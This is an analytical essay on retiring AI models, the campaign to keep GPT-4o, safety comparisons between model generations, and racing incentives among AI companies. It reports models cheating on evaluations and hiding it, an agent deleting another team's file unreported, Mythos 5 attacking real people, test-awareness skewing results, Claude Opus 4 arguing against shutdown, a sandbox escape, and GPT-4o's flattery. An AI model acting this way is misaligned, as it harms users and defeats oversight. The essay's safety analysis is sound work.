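### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o has the most persistent defenders of any retired model and has also drawn some of the most serious safety complaints. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows the rescue campaign from its beginning.

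In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively and go along with plainly dangerous decisions. OpenAI reversed the update within days. That August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Users complained to the chief executive, Sam Altman, during a public question session, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. In late September, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT sometimes passed the conversation to a different model when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects. OpenAI said this was a safety measure.

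By then, families had begun to sue the company. In November 2025, seven more lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 15 days. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer versions offered the warmth and creative help its users had asked for. Organisations with business, enterprise or education plans could keep using it in their custom assistants until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

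Campaigners reasonably disputed the 0.1% figure because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. If one user in nineteen pays, as one estimate for the United States suggests, then 0.1% of all users is about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. That is still a small minority, but OpenAI has so many users that it could be several hundred thousand people.

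More than 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices two weeks after the removal. By October, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available, but only 472 had signed a newer one asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights for research. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group also asked for the weights, or at least for a promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners by October.

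GPT-4o's users were more attached to that version than to its maker, since some posted proof that they had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. Whether they were entrenched depends on what counts as a better model. GPT-5 was more capable, but it may have been a worse product for users who wanted a companion or a particular style of conversation. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that the campaign to keep GPT-4o included both people who relied on it for work and people who valued its company.

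The warmth that made GPT-4o popular is also hard to separate from the behaviour described in the lawsuits. A model that responds sympathetically to everything can comfort one person and encourage another in a dangerous belief. Nobody outside OpenAI has the data to tell whether GPT-4o helped more people than it harmed.

Less famous retirements have also drawn complaints. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that some users called the model's successor inferior when OpenAI announced the date in November 2026.

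### What "safer" can mean

An older model may be safer because it is less capable of doing harm. The coalition that wants GPT-4o's weights argues that OpenAI rated the model low risk in 2024 for cyberattacks, biological threats and acting autonomously. If such a model's safeguards fail, an attacker gains little. But keeping GPT-4o available doesn't stop that attacker from using a newer model. The benefit goes mainly to customers who use the weaker model in place of a stronger one, such as a bank that wants an assistant with access to customer records but little skill at breaking into other systems. The three ratings also don't cover emotional manipulation, the subject of the lawsuits.

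A model may also be safer after long use because people have had time to discover where it fails and to build checks around those failures. Some harms take a long time to appear. The seven lawsuits came 18 months after GPT-4o's release, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 will each have spent less than six months in ChatGPT. If either caused a similar harm, the public might learn about it a year after the model had gone. Some of the experience with one version applies to the next, but nobody has measured how much. Understanding a fault also doesn't remove it. GPT-4o's weakness was well known after the flattery episode, but its users were still exposed to it.

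The remaining possibility is that the older model behaves better in tests. This is the easiest to check, because testers can give both versions the same tasks.

### Older and newer models on the same tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, measured how often models cheated while searching for a hidden code in a simulated computer system. Cheating meant breaking the task's rules or going outside its limits, for example by attacking the test software. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models, each tested 475 times.

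| Model | Release | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 12.6% |

These differences are small enough to be chance. The rates correspond to about 67, 54 and 60 runs, and the largest gap, 2.7 percentage points, is only a little more than its standard error of about 2.2. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that cheating does not clearly rise or fall as models become more capable, and that it depends heavily on how the maker trained them.

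A newer model can be more dangerous than an older one even if it cheats no more often. AISI warns that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage and are harder to detect. If GPT-5.6 cheats about as often as GPT-5.4 but is better at breaking into systems, it is less safe.

GPT-5.6 Sol looks worse in a different set of tests by METR (2026), which detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that a test's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A model that seems about as honest as its predecessors in one laboratory's tests can therefore seem less honest than all of them in another's.

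The security company Gray Swan started publishing its own comparisons in December 2026. Its cheating test gives AI agents ordinary jobs in 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion.

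Google's models showed the clearest improvement. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, while Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the newer Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. But Flash belongs to Google's cheaper class of models, so the gap may reflect the class as well as the generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which the tracker dates to six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs, so even Google models of nearly the same age can differ by a factor of two.

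The tracker also launched too late for many older models. By then, OpenAI had shut down GPT-4 and o1 on its ordinary API, and Anthropic had retired Claude Opus 4.1. Outside researchers can't easily run new tests on a closed model after its maker has withdrawn it.

The clearest evidence that a successor behaved better is that newer Claude models attacked less often than Claude Mythos 5 when AISI replayed an accidental incident from its own testing. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5 and reports that it had submitted malicious code to a real software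 project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Anthropic found much the same in a separate investigation. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm less often than Mythos 5 in a replayed scenario, though still at worrying rates. Replacing models has a safety advantage because developers can train a new version to avoid a fault they found in the old one.

### When a model notices that it is being tested

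In AISI's replays, the newer Claude models also stated more often that they were in a test. That makes their lower rate of attacks harder to interpret, because a model may behave well in a test and badly in real use.

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 10% of the runs in which it doesn't notice the test and never misbehaves when it does notice. If it notices 20% of tests, the measured rate is

10% × (1 − 0.2) = 8%.

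Its successor misbehaves in 12% of the runs in which it doesn't notice but recognises 60% of tests, so testers measure

12% × (1 − 0.6) = 4.8%.

The new model appears to misbehave just over half as often as the old one, but in ordinary use it would misbehave slightly more often.

Testers could exclude runs in which a model mentions being tested and compare the rest. This helps only if models that notice a test say so. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning, so they may also notice tests without mentioning them. The remaining runs may not be typical either, because the scenarios that are easiest to recognise as tests could also be the most tempting.

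Newer models don't always mention the possibility of a test more often than older ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no case of sabotage. In that study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that possibility less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

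A model can also detect a test without being able to work out how to pass it. In one assessment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to infer what the evaluators wanted. According to Forkast, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring in about 70% of the samples where it tried.

In cybersecurity exercises, the bias could run the other way. A model that believes it is attacking a simulation has less reason to hold back, so it may behave worse in the test than in real use. Anthropic investigated incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected Claude to the internet. But when AISI tested this explanation by telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

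### Anthropic's commitments

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and every model it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little compared with running a model, and it lets Anthropic bring the model back later. The promise doesn't give anyone outside the company access or cover what would happen to the weights if Anthropic closed.

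Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and records any preferences about future models. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users who would miss the model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published advice for those users. It has not promised to act on models' requests, and it accepts that the interview setting can influence the answers.

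Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat application and to API customers who ask for it. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company chose Opus 3 because many users loved its character, researchers found it interesting, and it was Anthropic's best-aligned model when released. After the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, the company also gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

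Anthropic gives four reasons for softening the retirement of its models. Three of them are that some users value a particular model, that researchers need old models for comparison, and that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Anthropic calls the last of these its most speculative reason.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that the prospect of replacement may make a model misbehave. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It mostly used ethical means, but it sometimes took harmful action when the scenario left it no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that models will have less reason to act this way if retirement is less final.

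The tests show that replacement can trigger misbehaviour in a contrived situation, but not that keeping a model's weights or interviewing it reduces that misbehaviour. Researchers could find out by running the same scenarios with and without a statement that the company will preserve the model, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't report such an experiment. Even if the statement helped, Anthropic would have to check that the model wasn't behaving better only because it had recognised the scenario.

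### The case for prompt retirement

Old models can also be a safety problem, because someone looking for help with a weapon will try whichever version has the weakest safeguards. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently, at least one in 50 would get through 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. A maker that kept an old model with safeguards as weak as Neon's available beside a new one with safeguards as strong as Astra's would lose much of the benefit of the stronger safeguards. This matters less if the old model knows too little to be useful to an attacker.

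Makers also have to maintain every model they keep in service. When they discover a new way around their safeguards, they need to test and fix each one. A company with 20 old models will probably do this less thoroughly than one with five.

The last people to stop using a model may be the most vulnerable to it. After OpenAI changed the default, some of the people who deliberately selected GPT-4o depended on it emotionally. Removing it abruptly could hurt them, but so could another year with a model that agreed with them too readily.

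Retirement deadlines help competition as well, since they push customers such as Verint to try other makers' models.

### Longer support, archives and safety comparisons

Makers can keep an older model available to some users after removing it for others. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes an optional transition period in which large organisations can keep using some older models. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 90 days' notice before retiring o3, but only 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5.

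A maker could also charge for longer support. If all 23,930 people who signed the GPT-4o petition paid $20 a month, OpenAI would collect about $5.7 million a year, enough to run 20 copies of a model at the invented price of $280,000 each. Many signatories would surely not pay, and GPT-4o may cost more to run. Still, this suggests that hardware costs alone didn't keep OpenAI from continuing to offer GPT-4o. The lawsuits and the work of maintaining another model may have mattered more.

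Researchers need much less than a full service because they can usually wait for results. A maker could load an old model for one week every three months and run all their requests then. At the same invented price, those four weeks a year would cost about $22,000 per copy. Engineers would still have to keep the model working on new hardware and software. Anthropic's access to Opus 3 by request is similar, except that the model stays available all year.

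Publishing the weights, as GPT-4o's supporters want, would relieve the maker of these costs, but nobody could withdraw the copies afterwards, and anyone could remove the safeguards. GPT-4o is the subject of lawsuits over its effect on vulnerable people, so limiting access to approved researchers seems better, at least until they have studied those effects.

Makers could also compare an old model's safety with its successor's before replacing it, and publish the results with the retirement notice. AISI, working with Anthropic, has already tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 alongside the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for how readily each would sabotage safety research. If an outside tester ran the comparison using private tasks, it would be harder for a maker to train the new model specifically to do well on it.

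Such a comparison would need more runs than testers usually do. A tester would need about 2,400 independent runs of each model, five times as many as AISI used, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between cheating rates of 14.1% and 11.4%. A few dozen runs would be enough to detect a large change, such as the one between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon.

If the successor turned out to be worse, the maker could keep the old model available for sensitive work until it fixed the problem. To allow for this, the comparison would have to finish well before the old model's last day. Sixty days' notice would leave little time to run the tests, argue about the results and warn the customers who had already begun to switch.

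## Whether fast displacement makes companies race

Makers also need time for safety tests before a release, and a maker that expects a rival to overtake it soon has a reason to cut those tests short. A race here means competition in which makers give up safety work for speed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses much the same idea, a willingness to trade some safety for a competitive advantage. Frequent releases alone don't make a race, since a company can release often and still test every model thoroughly.

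AI companies have worried about racing for years. OpenAI said in its Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it was concerned the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. It is less clear whether easy switching strengthens or weakens this pressure.

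| | Reason to hurry | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Low switching costs | A lead earns money only briefly, so a delay uses up much of it | Customers who leave during a delay can come back |
| High switching costs | Customers won early stay for years | A secure incumbent loses little by taking its time |

### What a two-month delay costs

Suppose a maker has finished a model that will be the best on the market until a rival releases a better one on a fixed date. The maker could spend two more months on safety work before releasing it. That delay would use up 17% of the lead if the rival's model is twelve months away, and 67% if it is three months away. Since 2024, the median holder of Epoch AI's record has kept it for 48 days, so a two-month delay would have used up the whole of the median lead.

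If being in the lead is worth an extra $100 million a month, though, a two-month delay costs the maker $200 million whether the lead lasts twelve months or three. The length of the lead matters because the maker has to recover what it spent on the model. If that was $250 million, the delay cuts the profit on a twelve-month lead from $950 million to $750 million, but it turns a $50 million profit on a three-month lead into a $150 million loss.

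The calculation depends heavily on the rival's date being fixed. If the rival also waits two months, the lead is unchanged and both companies earn their money later. The heads of two leading companies seem to see it this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

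The cost of a delay also depends on whether customers come back. Suppose customers worth $20 million a month in profit move to a rival on the first day of a two-month delay. If all of them return when the new model comes out, the maker loses $40 million. If a tenth of them stay with the rival for another 22 months, the loss is $84 million, and if all of them do, it is $480 million. When switching is easy, a delay may therefore use up much of a short lead but do little lasting damage.

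Many business customers could return quite easily, because most of those paying Anthropic or OpenAI in Ramp's data already pay both. But a customer that has built and tested a system around the rival's model may keep using that model until something forces a change.

### Being first and being ahead

Two economic models lead to opposite conclusions about switching costs because they reward companies for different things. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each have a new technology that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it and release it in the next period. If only one releases now, it keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives later, partly because of switching costs, so the model rewards releasing first.

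Take a technology with a 20% chance of being unsafe. It earns 1 in a period if it is safe and costs the company 4.5 in liability if it isn't. Releasing it untested is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1 on average, so the two companies together would do better to wait. Suppose also that tests catch every fault, that both technologies are safe 72% of the time, and that the second period matters as much as the first. If k is the share that the first company keeps, going first brings an extra gain of

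0.72 × (k − 0.5).

| Share the first company keeps | Gain from going first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.036 | Both wait |
| 60% | 0.072 | Both wait or both rush |
| 65% | 0.108 | Both rush |

At 65%, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.1, so each company releases early whatever the other does. At 60%, a company prefers to wait if its rival waits. But if its rival releases early, the company does too, because the two then share the market and the expected loss, and the added loss of 0.05 is less than the gain. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

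If the first company kept only half the market, neither company would rush. However, this result assumes that an untested release loses money on average. If it makes money, both companies release immediately, even when customers can switch freely, because the income from a brief lead is enough to make them hurry.

Choi and colleagues also find that competition makes companies release too slowly in some cases. If the two technologies tend to share the same faults and testing misses many of them, each company may wait to see what happens to the other.

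In *Racing to Ruin*, companies profit from being ahead now, whether or not they were first. Two companies keep improving their technology until they decide to stop, and the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits rises as the more advanced one progresses. Each company's market share depends on its relative capability, and a number γ measures how sharply customers respond to a gap. When each company can see immediately whether the other has stopped, neither goes further than

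t = (1/κ) × ln[(β + γ/2) / λ₀],

where β is the rate at which better technology enlarges the prize, λ₀ is the initial risk and κ is how fast the risk grows.

With values from one of the paper's charts (β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4), the limit rises from 1.0 if customers ignore capability gaps to 3.5 if γ is 1, and the rate of disaster at the limit rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Low switching costs presumably make customers respond more sharply to capability, so companies keep advancing despite a greater risk of disaster.

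Lower switching costs therefore weaken the incentive to be first and strengthen the incentive to stay ahead. Developers on OpenRouter seem to reward being ahead or cheap much more than having been first, as xAI's rapid rise and fall there suggests. ChatGPT's hold on the general public looks more like a reward for being first. A company may feel pressure both to keep improving its coding models quickly and to release new kinds of consumer products early.

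### What an incumbent has to lose

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described what economists now call the replacement effect. Suppose an incumbent maker earns $100 million a month from its current model, and a better one would earn $150 million. The incumbent gains only $50 million by releasing it, because the new model replaces the old one's income. A newcomer with no existing income to replace would gain the full $150 million. A secure incumbent can therefore be more cautious, since it gains less from the release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a good example of a release that mostly replaced its maker's own product.

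Arrow's comparison assumes that the incumbent keeps its $100 million if it does nothing. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked in 1982 what happens if a newcomer will otherwise innovate first. Suppose the newcomer would then earn $70 million and the incumbent's income would fall to $40 million, because competition lowers prices. By innovating first, the incumbent would earn $150 million instead of $40 million, a gain of $110 million. The newcomer would gain only $70 million by innovating first, so the incumbent has more reason to hurry.

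Their argument works best when the winner can shut the loser out, for example with a patent. No AI release has shut out rivals, who usually have something comparable within weeks or months, so the lasting benefit of moving first is worth much less than $110 million a month.

Switching costs help determine which of the two arguments applies. If nearly all customers would stay with the old model after a rival's release, the incumbent might still earn $90 million a month, and moving first would gain it only $60 million. If most would leave, the incumbent would lose the old income anyway, so protecting that income is little reason to wait. Both arguments explain why a company wants a new model sooner, but neither includes safety. Wanting a model sooner leads to a race only if the company speeds up by skipping safety work rather than by hiring more people or buying more chips.

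### Narrow leads and many rivals

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

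A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much they mind losing. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team chooses

s = Δ / e,

where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader takes precautions of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If losing matters a quarter as much (e = 0.25), precautions rise to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Both Δ and e are low in a market where leads are small but customers are easy to win back. Safety depends on the ratio of Δ to e, so we can't predict how reckless companies will be from the size of their leads alone.

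The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| What teams know, and how much they mind losing | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, e = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone's capability, e = 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability, e = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Everyone's capability, e = 0.5 | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts those resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to be worse off for it. The successful entry of DeepSeek and Moonshot could therefore benefit customers but reduce safety.

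Armstrong and colleagues also find that teams take fewer precautions when they know more about one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find nearly the opposite. In their model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. It is harder for them to hold back when each can hide its latest work until release, because either one can build up a lead before its rival responds.

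The results differ mainly because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, for a single race with one winner, and so cannot react to what they see. AI companies compete repeatedly and watch each other closely, so the newer model probably fits them better on this point.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some experimental evidence. It paired 338 people in a game where each repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The odds that a player chose unsafe development nearly doubled after their rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also seemed more willing to take risks, though this result was statistically significant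 in only one of the two fullest analyses.

The researchers had not planned to test either effect, and the experiment didn't support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Individuals playing a short game also have no regulators, employees or reputation to worry about.

### Careful incumbents and less careful newcomers

A well-known company can suffer more from a safety failure than a little-known one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this affects market entry. In the paper, two companies each train a simple statistical model (a linear regression) and decide how to divide their training examples between performance and safety, two goals that partly conflict. The public tolerates fewer safety failures from the incumbent, so the incumbent has to use more of its examples for safety.

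An entrant can then match the incumbent's performance with much less data. Even if the incumbent has unlimited data, the entrant needs only a finite amount, because the incumbent's safety examples put a ceiling on its performance. When the incumbent's data is limited, the amount the entrant needs grows in proportion to

(incumbent's data)^c.

With settings based on language models, c falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the incumbent grows. At 0.75, an incumbent that multiplies its data by 16 forces the entrant to multiply its own by only 8. At 0, collecting more data doesn't protect the incumbent.

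An entrant's advantage shrinks if it has to be nearly as safe as the incumbent. A safety rule that applies only to large companies would therefore make entry easier, partly by allowing entrants to be less careful. If customers can switch easily, the incumbent will lose business to entrants sooner and have more reason to loosen its own standards, although its reputation limits how much it can loosen them.

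In the model, customers care only about performance. But customers can leave an AI model for being unreliable as well as for being slow, and Lindy spent weeks checking that its users would still trust its assistant. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition generally leads companies that build products on an AI model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the AI model may invest too little, because others receive part of the benefit.

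This kind of pressure probably works best against harms that customers notice. A business will soon replace an assistant that emails the wrong client, but it doesn't have the same reason to replace a model that is slightly too helpful to someone else who is planning an attack.

### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI both slowed down and hurried in the second half of 2026. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that new monitoring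 added about 20% to computing costs.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. In *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, Gangwar (2026) calls this pace "breakneck speed".

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

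This counts against the simplest version of the racing argument, in which companies always choose a short lead over safety. OpenAI gave up between two and six weeks with an improved flagship while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were alternating in first place. It doesn't seem to have lost many customers. In October, the share of Ramp's businesses paying OpenAI held steady and their spending on its tokens rose slightly, though both might have risen more if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out.

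The replacement effect also gave OpenAI a reason to wait. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and still bringing in money, so OpenAI had less to lose from a delay than a company with nothing else to sell.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the decision. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for businesses.

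Release dates depend on more than competition, and politics could have contributed to the cancellation. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer.

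The speed of the replacement is equally hard to interpret. OpenAI's engineers may have fixed the fault quickly, or pressure from Google and Anthropic may have shortened the work. The public never had access to GPT-6.1 Astra, so independent researchers can't easily compare it with GPT-6.2 Astra to see how much the delay achieved.

### Google's four models in seven weeks

Google's release of four models between the end of September and 18 November looks more like a race. Google had gone a long time without a new top model while its rivals moved ahead, and a burst of releases after falling behind is roughly what one would expect from the experiment.

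But the dates don't show how much testing each model received. A company can train several models in parallel over many months and finish them at about the same time, so each could have had a long safety review. Google also offered Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users at first, which a company trying to win customers as fast as possible would be less likely to do. The last model of the series, Gemini 4 Neon, was not the worst behaved, since it cheated less than half as often as Gemini 4 Hydrogen in Gray Swan's tests.

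To find out whether competition shortens safety work, researchers would need to know when each model finished training, how many days the safety teams then had, and whether managers cut that time after a rival's release. Companies rarely publish this information. Even with it, researchers would need to study more than a few releases, because rivals often release models at about the same time for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the arrival of new chips.

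### A limit for everyone

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced their support (Fudenberg and Koh). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that on 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

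On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but left the exact threshold open. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position.

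Gan's model supports the case for a common rule. It covers a period in which AI automates more and more of AI research, and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies go at full speed. Three competing companies finish the period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly and the risk falls much less. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, with no limit on research, lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

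These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of competition so that companies in the model would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore assumes that companies race. It also leaves out income from customers, so it cannot show whether easy switching makes companies race harder.

A common limit needs a measure that companies can't easily get around. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Roughly, a model that gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

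Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. A model can become much better at such tasks without predicting text any better, so a company could stay under the limit and keep racing.

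Both companies were willing to discuss limits in public during the exchange, but their motives are unclear. Their executives may be worried about the danger, or they may want rules that suit their own position. OpenAI made its proposal about two weeks after its newest flagship had come second to Anthropic's, and a company slightly behind could gain from a limit that makes the leading company wait. Critics of the September calls to slow down had already warned that government intervention could protect established companies and their profits.

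The delay calculation assumes that a rival's release date is fixed, which would no longer be true if every serious competitor observed the same limit. If all of them had to spend two months on the same safety checks, a three-month lead would still last three months. But if one capable rival stayed outside the agreement, a company three months ahead of it would still lose 67% of that lead.

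## Whether a field with several leaders can last

The damage one outsider can do to a shared limit depends on who else is near the frontier and whether the same companies will still be there in a few years. A field is multipolar if several makers or states have comparable AI and none can dominate the rest. Calling such a field stable may mean that several makers stay comparable for years, even if the leader changes. It may also mean that no maker or state has a reason to strike first, for instance by sabotaging a rival's data centres, or to seize control while it can.

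Two equally strong states can still fight if one fears that the other will suddenly pull ahead. Suppose a state values the present balance at 1, control over its rival at 3 and a failed attempt to take control at −5. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 3p − 5(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 75%. Suppose the state also sees an even chance that its rival will take control if it waits, which would be as bad as a failed attempt. Waiting is then worth −2, and an attempt is better than waiting if p is above 37.5%. The states are still equally strong, but the fear has halved the probability of success at which an attempt is worthwhile.

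### What market share leaves out

Sales and token counts are poor measures of strategic capability, meaning what a company or state could do with its best AI if it chose to. DeepSeek leads in usage on OpenRouter with models well below the frontier, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5 from the public.

Unreleased models can also change estimates of how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz notes that, from Anthropic's public models alone, someone could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the internal models makes that argument much harder to sustain and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. Mowshowitz also quotes Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. That figure is loose, but companies clearly can do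 more with a model than their customers can.

A company could lose customers while improving its strategic position. If it moved half its chips from serving customers to research, its market share would probably fall, but its next model might arrive sooner.

### The argument from frequent changes of leader

The case for a lasting balance rests on four premises:

1. First place changes hands often.
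2. It does so because rivals can catch up, and not because leaders choose to wait.
3. Whatever lets rivals catch up will still work in a few years.
4. No leader can do anything irreversible in the weeks or months it is ahead.

If all four are true, a company that falls behind can expect to recover, and has little reason to do anything desperate.

Models have held first place for a median of 48 days since 2024, but nearly half the changes on Epoch AI's list were from one OpenAI model to another. A field can be very concentrated even when three companies trade first place. All three are American, so the US government has power over every recent record-holder. In a crisis, it could ask for much more than the staggered release it requested for GPT-5.6, and the three competitors might then act like a single company.

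The evidence that rivals can catch up is better. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the gap between top models is shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost disappeared. But the report describes 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was well behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis' harder tests of October 2026.

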